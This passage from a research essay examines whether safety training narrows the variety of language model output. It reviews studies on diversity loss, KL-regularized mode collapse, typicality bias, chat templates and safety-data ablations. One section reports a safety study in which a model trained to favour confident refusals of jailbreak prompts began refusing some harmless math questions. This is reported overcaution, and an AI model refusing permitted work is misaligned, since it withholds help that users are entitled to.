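One limit of this method is that the Think model never learned to answer without reasoning, so it might behave oddly when made to do so, for reasons unrelated to variety. However, the Instruct assistant does learn to answer directly, and its outputs are just as uniform.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only, on the six tasks where a program can check them. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than a tenth of the lost diversity on one set of programming problems, 38% on another, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, and 83% on instructions about format. Some of the loss that critics object to is therefore a loss of mistakes, but on most of these tasks a good part of it is a loss of variety among correct answers.

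The absolute numbers of distinct answers are small. On the school mathematics problems, the base model gave about eight or nine correct answers out of sixteen, equivalent to about 1.7 distinct answers. The assistants gave about fifteen correct answers, equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.6 distinct ones. Larger batches have more room for variety, so the comparison favours the assistants if anything, but their correct answers were still less varied.

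The remaining variety is useful even in mathematics. A common technique is to ask a model the same question sixteen times and keep its most frequent answer. This raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think assistant's by 0.4, because sixteen nearly identical answers contain little more information than one. Think also had less to gain, since it was far more accurate to begin with.

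The six tasks don't include stories, because no program can check whether a story is correct. We therefore don't know how much of the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 comes from a drop in nonsense, and the main objection to the first premise concerns this uncertainty.

### Counting only what a user could keep

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety has little practical value unless the outputs are good. They propose counting the different usable outputs a model produces in a fixed number of attempts. They find that assistants are more diverse than base models by this measure, and that preference-trained assistants are more diverse than those trained with SFT alone.

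Most of their evidence comes from programs. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks that describe the input, for example lists of four real numbers, and let the model decide what to compute from it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on all of those inputs. This method needed no human or AI judge, and it didn't count programs as different when only their variable names differed.

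When Shypula and colleagues looked only at the valid programs, however, those from preference-trained models were more repetitive than those from SFT models. The preference-trained models produced more variety overall because many more of their programs worked.

Both results can hold at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 10 run and 9 of those do different things. A preference-trained model also writes 32, of which 20 run and 13 of those do different things. The preference-trained model produces more distinct working programs, but only 65% of its working programs are distinct, compared with 90% for the SFT model. Which model is better depends on whether the user wants the most distinct working programs from 32 attempts or the most variety among the programs that work.

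For programs, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models produced more distinct good outputs per attempt, but with less diversity among those good outputs. This agrees with what Karouzos and colleagues found on their checkable tasks. The claim that preference-trained models "keep more diversity among good outputs" is therefore easy to get wrong.

Which model does better also depends on how many attempts a user makes. The model with the higher success rate is likely to do better over a handful of attempts, but one that succeeds less often and repeats itself less could catch up over thousands. Karouzos and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yue and others in which, on reasoning problems, base models overtook models trained by reinforcement learning once both could make many attempts.

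The evidence on stories is weaker. Shypula and colleagues used 100 prompts from the same collection of Reddit story premises that Karouzos and colleagues drew on. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave each story a quality score from 0 to 1 and each pair of stories a similarity score on the same scale. The diversity of a pair was then

quality of story A × quality of story B × (1 − similarity).

The diversity score for a pair of stories multiplies their two quality ratings by one minus their similarity. Bad stories are still included, but quality weighs heavily because both ratings enter the product. Two base-model stories with a quality of 0.4 each and a similarity of 0.2 would score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.128. Two assistant stories with a quality of 0.8 each and a similarity of 0.7 would score higher, at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.192, even though they are far more alike.

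Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than base models on the weighted measure, but were 4.6 standard deviations less diverse on the same judge's similarity scores without the weights. An effect above 0.8 counts as large. The finding that assistants' stories resemble one another more therefore survives the objection, though a user who values quality enough may still be better off with the assistant.

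That seems right, and for most users it probably settles which model to use. But the weighted score depends on the judge's preferences. If GPT-4.1 mini gives low marks to strange stories, a strange but good story from a base model adds little to that model's score. West and Potts' human judges made this kind of judgment about poems. They called one model's best poems the most original but generally preferred others.

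The first premise therefore holds for variety of meaning. When a base model and an assistant answer the same prompt many times, the assistant's answers are more similar in meaning, and errors explain only part of the difference where anyone has been able to check. The premise is false if it means that assistants use a narrower range of words, since the Olmo 3 assistants used a wider range in stories. It is also false, at least for programs, if it means that assistants produce fewer different usable results per attempt.

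### Different models, similar answers

Jiang and colleagues found that switching from one assistant to another may add little variety, because different models give similar answers. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Alibaba models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

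These similarities sound very high, but it is hard to know what to compare them with. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but such pairs have little in common because they mostly answer different requests. One might describe a new religion while the other explains what would happen with twice as much oxygen in the air.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the original study's data. They took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models. Two answers can evidently reach 0.7 just by being short, fluent responses to the same question.

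After this correction, the models still converge, but by less than the original comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues had found a similarity above 0.8 in 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Among pairs with different ideas, the share was between 20% and 32%, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the ideas.

A second look has also changed the description of the best-known example, in which models compare time to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the wider study. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no sizeable second group, which hardly makes the models look more inventive. However, time was among the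 least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is a poor guide to how models behave in general.

The larger gap in this evidence is that nobody has collected a good set of human answers to the same requests. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a hundred people might well use it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

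Jiang and colleagues also didn't compare their models with the corresponding base models, so their study can't show that post-training made the models alike. They leave open whether the similarity comes from pretraining data, post-training, or models learning from one another's output. Their finding does make the uniformity of assistants more worrying, because it means that switching to a different assistant helps less.

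### Assistants compared with people

The story-chain study that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 does have a human comparison. Six different people worked in turn on each story in the all-human chains, and six fresh copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did the same in the all-AI chains. All the chains used the same four prompts. The researchers watched for pasted text and removed 40 of the 467 stories they collected across all conditions, mostly to exclude work that people might not have written themselves.

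Independent readers rated the all-AI stories more creative on average than the all-human stories, at 5.10 versus 4.35 on a seven-point scale. But AI stories from the same prompt were more alike, with an average distance in meaning of 0.19, compared with 0.53 for the human stories. Two of the AI chains independently came up with a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for losing his daughter. Given the same prompt, one group of people wrote about the joy of a machine waking up, and another wrote about scientists who dread it.

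Revision did little to make the AI stories differ from one another. Li and colleagues had another language model classify the changes, and it classified 44% of the AI contributors' changes as paraphrase, whereas people more often cut or transformed parts of the plot. Much of the similarity seems to come from the first idea, since the final stories were more varied when a person handled only the plan and AI did all the writing afterwards. This did not lower the stories' creativity ratings.

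The study compares one assistant with many people, so it can't show what post-training did. GPT-4 Turbo's base model might have produced similar plots, or no finished stories at all. The model is also old for 2026, and the researchers ran it at a temperature of 0.5, which favours its likeliest choices. The study does indicate how large the gap in variety can be across many stories. Readers who see one story at a time can reasonably prefer the assistant's, but its stories taken together are much less varied than those a group of people would write.

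Other studies look at text that people write with an assistant's help. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which story ideas from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike. They also describe one by Anderson and others in which people who used ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas. Both experiments compared people who had help with people who didn't, and a shared source of suggestions could make writers more alike however its developer had trained it. In a more relevant experiment by Padmakumar and He, which Shypula and colleagues summarise, essays written with a model trained by RLHF were less diverse than essays written with a base model. But the RLHF model had been through all of post-training, not just safety training. To isolate the effect of safety training on co-writing, researchers would have to give people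 two assistants that differed only in their safety data.

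## How training narrows content and style

Preference training can put a lighthouse in half of a model's stories even if judges only slightly prefer lighthouse stories. This can happen without any rule against other stories, because the usual training objective turns small differences in score into large differences in probability.

### From a slight preference to a near-certainty

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Chasing the score alone could ruin the model's grammar and coherence, so the developer also penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the objective in this form:

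maximise: average r(y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to its possible answers, and π_base for those of the starting model, which in a full recipe has usually been through SFT already. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln[π(y)/π_base(y)] over the trained model's own answers. It is 0 when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. A larger β weakens the penalty, and so weakens the pull back to the base model. (Some papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which reverses its meaning.)

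The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

The number Z just makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same solution. Z cancels when we compare two answers a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_base(a)/π_base(b)] × exp(β × [r(a) − r(b)])

Suppose that a base model is three times as likely to set a story in a lighthouse as in a laundromat, and that the lighthouse story scores 0.5 higher. With β = 10, the exponential is e⁵, or about 148, so the odds become about 445 to 1. The laundromat's share of the two falls from one in four to one in 446. The result depends heavily on β:

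| β | Odds multiplied by | Lighthouse to laundromat | Laundromat's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 to 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 8.2 to 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 12 | 37 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 148 | 445 to 1 | 0.2% |

A gap of 0.5 is a mild preference. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which judges choose the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−d) when the gap is d. For a gap of 0.5, that is 62%. If the base model were equally likely to use either setting and β were 1, the trained model would choose the lighthouse 62% of the time, matching the judges' split. At β = 10, it would choose the lighthouse more than 99% of the time, even though 38% of the judges preferred the laundromat.

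No two stories are word for word the same, so this reasoning is more useful when applied to groups of answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies it to problem-solving strategies and derives a minimum for the best strategy's probability after training. If the base model uses the best strategy 10% of the time, and that strategy scores at least 0.5 more than every other, then at β = 10 the ideal trained model uses it at least 94% of the time. A model can therefore almost stop using its other strategies while still phrasing the best one in many ways.

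### Why the objective favours a single kind of answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that losing variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so better data, more computing power and a perfect optimiser would not prevent it. They describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as commonly used. At that weight, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

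Equal rewards don't restore variety either. When a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1, the exponential is the same for all of them, so their relative odds stay as they were in the base model. Training removes the mistakes, but if the base model writes an unusual proof a hundredth as often as the standard one, the ideal trained model does too, whatever the value of β.

A rare answer can become as likely as a common one only if it scores higher, and even then only at one value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues built a small example in which the rarer answer scored 1.0 and the more common one 0.75, and calculated that the two would be equally likely at a β of about 7.6. When they ran the training with different values of β, the preferred answer switched somewhere between 6.7 and 10. In a case like this, adjusting β mostly changes which answer the model prefers.

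GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had already favoured before training. They then added a bonus for good answers that were unlikely under the starting model, just large enough to offset their rarity. Many of the runs with this bonus ended with a nearly even mix of the two numbers.

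The ordinary runs collapse more than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the ideal model keeps the starting odds between 1 and 2, so unless those odds were already very lopsided, something else must have eliminated the second number. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapses to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only resists them and needs careful tuning. An average weights each outcome by how often the model produces it, which could favour an answer that is already common. Chance may also contribute, because a model that happens to produce only 1s for a while earns no reward for 2s.

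Another proposed cause is the direction in which developers calculate the KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual account. SFT minimises the forward divergence, which penalises a model for missing any part of the target distribution and so encourages it to cover the whole distribution. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, which lets a model settle on one part. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore treats minimising the forward divergence as the ideal solution and proposes a workable approximation.

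GX-Chen and colleagues accept this account for simple models that can't match the target's shape. But a language model is flexible enough to match a target with several peaks under either divergence, and they argue that the problem is a target with only one peak. A model that covers every part of such a target still produces one kind of answer. Switching to a forward penalty also leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged, and it did not prevent the collapse in the 1-or-2 task.

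*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the base model could give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is sound, but that probability can be so small, for example 10⁻⁴³, that no user will ever see the answer.

The formula describes the result of training to the optimum, but real runs stop earlier. Karouzos and colleagues report that the last stage of Olmo 3's training uses no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective favours keeping alternatives. On school mathematics, the Instruct line lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage, which fits the theory. But the Think line, which SFT had already narrowed severely, became slightly more varied on most tasks. The objective permits collapse, but how much occurs depends on the task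 and the model's state before this stage.

This mechanism doesn't depend on safety content. The 1-or-2 task has no harmful answers, and the formula works the same way whether the score rewards a refusal, a rhyme or a correct sum. Safety training could narrow a model by amplifying a preference for harmless answers, but training on any other preference could narrow it in the same way.

### Judges who prefer familiar text

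The equal-reward case assumes that judges score equally good answers equally. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they don't, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Psychologists have found, for example, that people like things more after seeing them repeatedly and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read. The paper calls the resulting skew in preference data "typicality bias".

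They model it by splitting the reward into the answer's real quality and a bonus for being typical, measured by its probability under a base model:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_base(y)

A positive α means that judges give typical answers extra credit. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal model gives

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^γ × exp(β r_true(y)), with γ = 1 + αβ

Among answers of equal quality, the second factor is the same for all, so training raises the base probabilities to a power γ greater than 1. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and γ is 3. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing each result by their total gives about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004. The third joke goes from appearing once in ten requests to once in 244. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five requests for a joke about cars all produced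 the same pun about a flat tyre and a fork in the road.

To test for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. An answer that was more probable by one standard deviation had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

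In four more preference collections, the chosen answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not match those pairs for correctness. In one collection, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rather than a person judged the answers.

The main difficulty is that probability and quality go together for good reasons. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective, and that quality falls at both extremes of probability. When two answers are equally correct, the clearer one may well be both more probable and more helpful. Some of the measured preference for typical text could therefore be a preference for clear text, which nobody would want to remove. HelpSteer's ratings also concern helpfulness, so the result may not apply to fiction, though the judges of West and Potts' poems had similar tastes.

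It is also hard to say how strongly the bias affects a trained model. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but their formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. With β = 10, γ would be only 1.03, and the bias would hardly matter. With β = 1,000, which means a much weaker pull toward the base model, γ would be about 3.9, and rare answers would almost disappear.

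Language models increasingly act as judges in preference training, which raises the worry that each generation of assistants will prefer blander text than the last. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely shifted their judgments towards predictable writing. Judges may still favour such writing, however. The paper cites earlier work in which a model's apparent preference for its own writing turned out to be a preference for any text it found easy to predict.

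Typicality bias can operate without safety data. If a developer deleted every comparison about harm but kept the same judges for jokes and stories, the bias would remain.

### Example answers from a few sources

SFT can narrow a model through its examples, even though it has no judges. Dierking and colleagues point out that if the training data pair a request with one answer, the model fits them perfectly by giving that answer a probability of 1. With many examples, the best fit reproduces their proportions. If nine out of ten example stories about the sea feature a lighthouse, a well-trained model will include a lighthouse in nine out of ten of its own sea stories. The forward divergence makes SFT cover the whole set of examples, but that set may be much narrower than what the base model could write.

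The danger is greatest when developers take the examples from only a few other models, called teachers. Olmo 3's Think line had two, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the line's heavy loss of diversity at the SFT stage to how similar the teachers' answers were. Their reason is that the loss appeared across all 15 tasks, including those whose prompts hardly overlapped with the training data. The model recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity after further training on the Instruct line's broader mix, which included answers from several OpenAI models.

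Teacher models can also pass on the effects of their own training. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 had been through post-training, so if preference training had led a teacher model to favour one plot, a student could acquire the same tendency through SFT alone. A researcher who looked only at the student's training would then attribute the tendency to SFT, when it began in the teacher's preference training.

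Some evidence seems to point the other way. Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarise work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness produced answers that all meant the same thing. The conflict disappears if the effect of SFT depends on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports that view, finding that models can start out less or more varied than the text they are supposed to match, and that SFT can move them closer to that text's level of variety in either case.

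Training on a narrow set of examples therefore makes a model's output less varied, whatever the subject. A model trained on algebra solutions written by only two teachers would produce less varied algebra solutions. Likewise, training on refusals written by one teacher would probably make a model's refusals alike, but it wouldn't explain why the characters in its stories are called Elias.

### The chat template

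An assistant normally receives a request inside a chat template, a fixed wrapper that marks where the user's turn begins and where the answer should start. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that this wrapper alone can narrow a model's output. They asked for a random piece of news 1,024 times with the template and 1,024 times without it. The topics included sport, health and politics without the template, but nearly all the stories were about science with it.

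The bare request produced more variety than the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across five assistants and nine tasks. On Reddit story premises, the average distance in meaning between one Llama 3 assistant's stories rose from 0.33 with the template to 0.42 without it. On a set of short everyday stories, it doubled from 0.19 to 0.38.

Yun and colleagues replaced the template's special markers with meaningless ones, and then with the plain words "user" and "assistant", to find out which part of the template mattered. Both versions gave less variety than the bare request, so even minimal dialogue formatting has some effect. The template also lowered token entropy early in the answer, where a story's topic and setting tend to be decided. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it, and asking the model to be creative barely increased the variety of stories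 written from the Reddit premises.

The template probably narrows output only through what the model learns about it in SFT. Before SFT, a marker that opens the user's turn means little to a model. Training then pairs it with assistant-like answers many thousands of times, so it becomes a cue for more of them. Leaving it out partly returns the model to its earlier behaviour, which is more varied but can be less accurate. In one model that Yun and colleagues trained, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39% with the template to 24% without it. They also didn't filter the stories for quality, so some of the extra variety may be incoherence.

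A better test is to leave the template out of training as well. Yun and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the same examples with and without the template. The version trained without it wrote more varied stories from Reddit premises, with an average distance of 0.53 compared with 0.42, and did slightly better at mathematics, scoring 44%. But on two sets of short stories, the distances rose only from 0.36 to 0.40 and from 0.38 to 0.39. Removing the template from training can evidently increase variety without lowering quality, but the size of the increase depends on the task.

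Both versions learned from the same examples, including the safety examples, so safety content can't explain the difference between them. The template can also act as a cue without such content. For example, a model trained only on recipes in a chat format could learn to associate the format with recipes.

### The assistant's voice

Narrowing also affects style, and experienced readers often recognise the result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) lists clichés, purple prose, too much exposition, a lack of subtext and mixed metaphors among the likely giveaways of AI writing. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report a classification of "slop", phrases that are orders of magnitude more common in models' writing than in people's. It has four types: character names, which are mostly a matter of content, and sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions, which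 are matters of style.

Complaints about this voice began soon after ChatGPT's release. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examined 4,374 stories that several OpenAI models wrote when prompted to write as different authors. A newer version of GPT-3.5 wrote more generic and repetitive stories than earlier assistants and did not seem to adapt to the author requested. The paper suggests "overalignment" as the cause, but it compared only finished models, so it can't show which part of their training was responsible.

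Developers can deliberately build a style into SFT examples. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a collection of 234,723 conversations in which the assistant's replies follow one of twelve set styles. The model that wrote the replies had to prioritize the user's instructions on format, length and tone, then rules on content, correctness and safety, then the assigned style. The training examples don't mention the style, so a model trained on them may adopt it by default. Style and safety are separate instructions here, so a developer could change one without changing the other.

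Preference training can strengthen a style that SFT has introduced. Model judges tend to rate longer answers higher, and the formula amplifies a small preference for length or polish just as it amplifies a preference for lighthouses. The chat template then helps trigger the learned style. In Yun and colleagues' news task, stories written with the template varied less in length, number of sentences and proportion of content words than stories written without it.

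Training on different text can weaken a model's recognisable AI style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, experts rated imitations of particular authors for quality and for closeness to the author's style. When models worked from a prompt alone, the two ratings correlated at 0.64, apparently because the AI style lowered both. After the researchers fine-tuned models on an author's own books, the correlation fell to 0.39. This evidence is indirect, since the correlation doesn't measure the AI style itself, but it suggests that much of that style depends on the texts a model last learned from, and that training on other texts can replace it.

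The assistant's voice therefore doesn't require safety training either, but safety training could well contribute to it. Examples that teach a model to handle sensitive requests calmly might also make the villains it writes calmer. None of these studies varied the safety data separately, so they can't show how large that contribution is.

### Varied wording, similar meaning

In the Olmo 3 assistants' stories, wording grew more varied while meaning converged. GX-Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real chat requests. Two standard reinforcement learning methods raised the model's score for varied wording from 0.41 to about 0.50, while the average distance in meaning between its answers fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The number of functionally different answers hardly changed.

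One explanation comes from the formula for the ideal model, in which answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. If the reward depends on plot and tone but not on the choice between "shore" and "coast", training will narrow the range of plots without changing the relative odds of the two words. Typicality bias should favour common words as well as common plots, so if it were the only cause, vocabulary would shrink too. The rise in varied wording therefore suggests other causes. Ornate example answers could widen a model's vocabulary, and a base model that gets stuck repeating itself would make the trained model look varied by comparison.

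Even this pattern depends on the stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks. This happened even in the Think line, where meaning became slightly more varied. Wording can therefore become more uniform while meaning becomes more varied, or the reverse, so widening a model's vocabulary may not make its stories more varied.

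## What can be traced to safety training itself

A model's output can narrow without any safety training, but safety training could still cause some or even most of the narrowing in real assistants. To measure its share, researchers would have to change only the safety data, which the study that critics cite most often did not do.

### Llama 2 before and after post-training

In that study, Mohammadi ran three experiments at a temperature of 1.0, comparing the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat version Meta made from it.

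In the first, each model invented customers one at a time and wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers had a wide range of names and nationalities and included every Myers-Briggs personality type. The chat model's customers were American, Chinese or occasionally Mexican, nearly all were women, and they had only six personality types. Emily and Samantha were especially common names. Almost all of the chat model's reviews were very positive, while the base model's ranged from clearly negative to very positive.

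In the second experiment, both models continued the words "Grace Hopper was". (Hopper was a computer scientist and US Navy admiral.) The base model's continuations were scattered on a plot of their embeddings, but the chat model's formed four clusters. Mohammadi then cut one of the chat model's biographies short, added "She was not", and let the model continue. It wrote that Hopper died at 114, though she died at 85, and then returned to its usual account of her career.

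In the third experiment, each model continued a sentence about the chief executive of a startup, and Mohammadi calculated the entropy of the five most likely tokens at each step. The chat model's average entropy was clearly lower.

These results support the first premise, that post-training makes output less varied, but they can't support the second, because the two versions of Llama 2 differ in everything Meta did after pretraining. Meta trained the chat model with SFT and then RLHF, using a reward that combined helpfulness and safety scores. Any of these could have made the output less varied. The customer experiment also used the chat template, which Yun and colleagues found can reduce variety by itself.

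The details don't suggest that safety training narrowed the output either. A customer who hates her coffee machine or is called Ruth is harmless, so safety training has no obvious reason to exclude her. If training against bias had shaped the customers, they would probably have had more than three nationalities. The cheerful reviews might come from training the model to be harmless, but they might equally come from training it to be pleasant.

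Mohammadi explains the loss with a simplified example of reinforcement learning in which a model names a chatbot. The model is at first equally likely to suggest "Jeepiti" and "Chats and Giggles", but "Jeepiti" gets the higher reward. After four updates, the model suggests "Jeepiti" more than 90% of the time. Neither name is safer than the other, so the same thing would happen to a model without any safety training. Mohammadi attributes the loss to debiasing in the paper's subtitle, "The Price of Debiasing Language Models", but neither the experiments nor this example shows that debiasing caused it.

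### A large dose of safety data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, came closer to testing safety data directly. They first gave LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, SFT on general instructions only. They then made four versions of the resulting model by training it on a mixture of 9,686 general and 10,796 safety examples, using a different preference method for each: DPO; PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF; KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad; and ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT.

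Safety examples made up 53% of this mixture, far more than the 5% to 18% in the open recipes described earlier. If safety data strongly reduced variety in ordinary answers, the effect should be easy to see here.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by a larger language model, and the diversity of sixteen answers to each harmless instruction. The diversity score averages three measures, based on embeddings, implication and wording. The last column covers instructions from a different source than the training data.

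| Version | Harmful answers | Diversity, familiar source | Diversity, new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 0.469 | 0.536 |
| PPO | 5.2% | 0.480 | 0.536 |
| DPO | 1.5% | 0.474 | 0.522 |
| KTO | 4.0% | 0.459 | 0.500 |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 0.485 | 0.559 |

The models became much safer, but their overall diversity hardly changed. The difference in safety was even larger on a harder set of harmful requests, where the SFT version gave harmful answers 91% of the time and the DPO version 2%.

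The combined score hides some narrowing of meaning, however, because more varied wording can offset it in the average. When Janiak and colleagues measured embedding distance alone, every method except ORPO reduced diversity at a temperature of 1.0. At a temperature of 0.1, the PPO version scored 0.253 for varied wording, compared with 0.201 for the SFT version, but the distance in meaning between its answers was almost the same.

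This comparison can't show whether the safety data caused the narrowing of meaning, because the SFT version had neither safety examples nor preference training and the other four had both. Janiak and colleagues write that their design isolates the added effect of safety preference data, but that would require another version of each model, trained by the same method on the 9,686 general examples alone.

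Still, the combined score is evidence that the safety data didn't greatly reduce overall diversity. If it had, the general examples would have had to raise diversity by about as much, which seems unlikely. This evidence comes from one small 2023 model answering everyday instructions, and the researchers didn't test stories.

Janiak and colleagues make one comparison with a model trained without safety data, and it concerns length. The team that built the general instruction data had earlier trained a PPO model on it, and that model became long-winded. Janiak and colleagues' own PPO model, trained with added safety examples, did not. They suggest that the safety examples weakened the preference for long answers. Safety data may therefore affect style on harmless prompts, though in this case it seems to have removed a trait that users dislike. Janiak and colleagues also adjusted the KL penalty,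 so the difference may not be due to the safety data alone.

### Training on safety alone

Another way to look for an effect is to train a finished assistant further on safety alone. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, did this with four assistants from the Llama and Qwen families, using 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset without example answers or human judgements.

Shen and colleagues' method relies on assistants being more confident when they refuse. They gave the models jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and measured the average token entropy of the responses, which is lower when a model is more confident. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, entropy averaged 0.48 for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones. Refusals usually start in one of a few familiar ways, whereas models have had little training in writing the harmful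 responses that jailbreaks produce.

Shen and colleagues used this difference as a reward. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and training favoured those with the lowest entropy, which were mostly refusals. Llama 3.1 went from resisting 84% of jailbreaks to resisting 99%. Entropy fell quickly and steadily in the Qwen model whose training they describe in most detail.

The researchers rewarded the model for low entropy, so the fall in entropy doesn't prove that safety training reduces variety. Rewarding low-entropy answers about gardening would presumably lower entropy too. The RLHF version they trained for comparison is more informative because its reward came from a separate model, not from entropy. Its entropy also fell, but gradually and less steadily.

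Even the RLHF result may be weak evidence about fiction. If a model refuses more often, its average entropy on harmful prompts will fall because refusals resemble one another, but its stories about a laundromat could be as varied as before. Shen and colleagues didn't give the models any creative prompts, so their results don't show whether the extra confidence spread beyond refusals.

Some effects did spread to harmless requests. Late in training, the version rewarded for low entropy occasionally refused harmless questions on a math test. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, the model resisted slightly more jailbreaks but scored 5.6 points lower on a general reasoning test.

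The harm to ordinary answers depended heavily on the training method. Shen and colleagues had a language model compare each version's answers to general requests with those of the original Llama 3.1, so a 50% win rate would mean a tie. The version rewarded for low entropy and the RLHF version each won 52% of the time, but the DPO version won 32% and the SFT version only 19%. The SFT version also got worse at mathematics, so its training may have done general damage, perhaps because its example answers were poor. Although these figures measure quality rather than variety, they suggest that even if safety training reduces variety, the amount may depend more on the training method than on the aim of safety.

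### Leaving the safety data out

The most direct evidence would come from removing the safety examples from a full training recipe. Tulu 3's developers did this at the SFT stage, and the model's safety scores fell while most of its other scores stayed about the same. Those other scores measured skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, which a model could keep while its stories became more or less varied. The developers did not measure how much the model's answers to the same prompt differed.

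Models can lose variety without any safety data, as the Reddit summaries and the 1-or-2 task showed. Safety data could still add to the loss in a full training recipe, since even a small share of calm, careful replies might make a model calmer and more careful everywhere. Safety training seems more likely to be a minor cause of the loss of variety in harmless output than the main one. But the evidence is indirect, and a single well-designed experiment could overturn this judgement.

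### An experiment that would settle the question

Such an experiment would keep the base model and post-training recipe the same and change only the safety data. The openly published Olmo models are a natural choice. No one seems to have published a comparison like this that measures variety in creative writing.

Simply deleting the safety examples would not be enough. A version trained without them would see fewer examples in total, and any difference might come from the shorter training. If the researchers kept the total fixed and added more safety data, the model would see fewer examples of everything else, including stories. They would therefore need other versions in which different material takes the place of the safety examples:

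| Version | Safety share | What takes the place of safety examples | What it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
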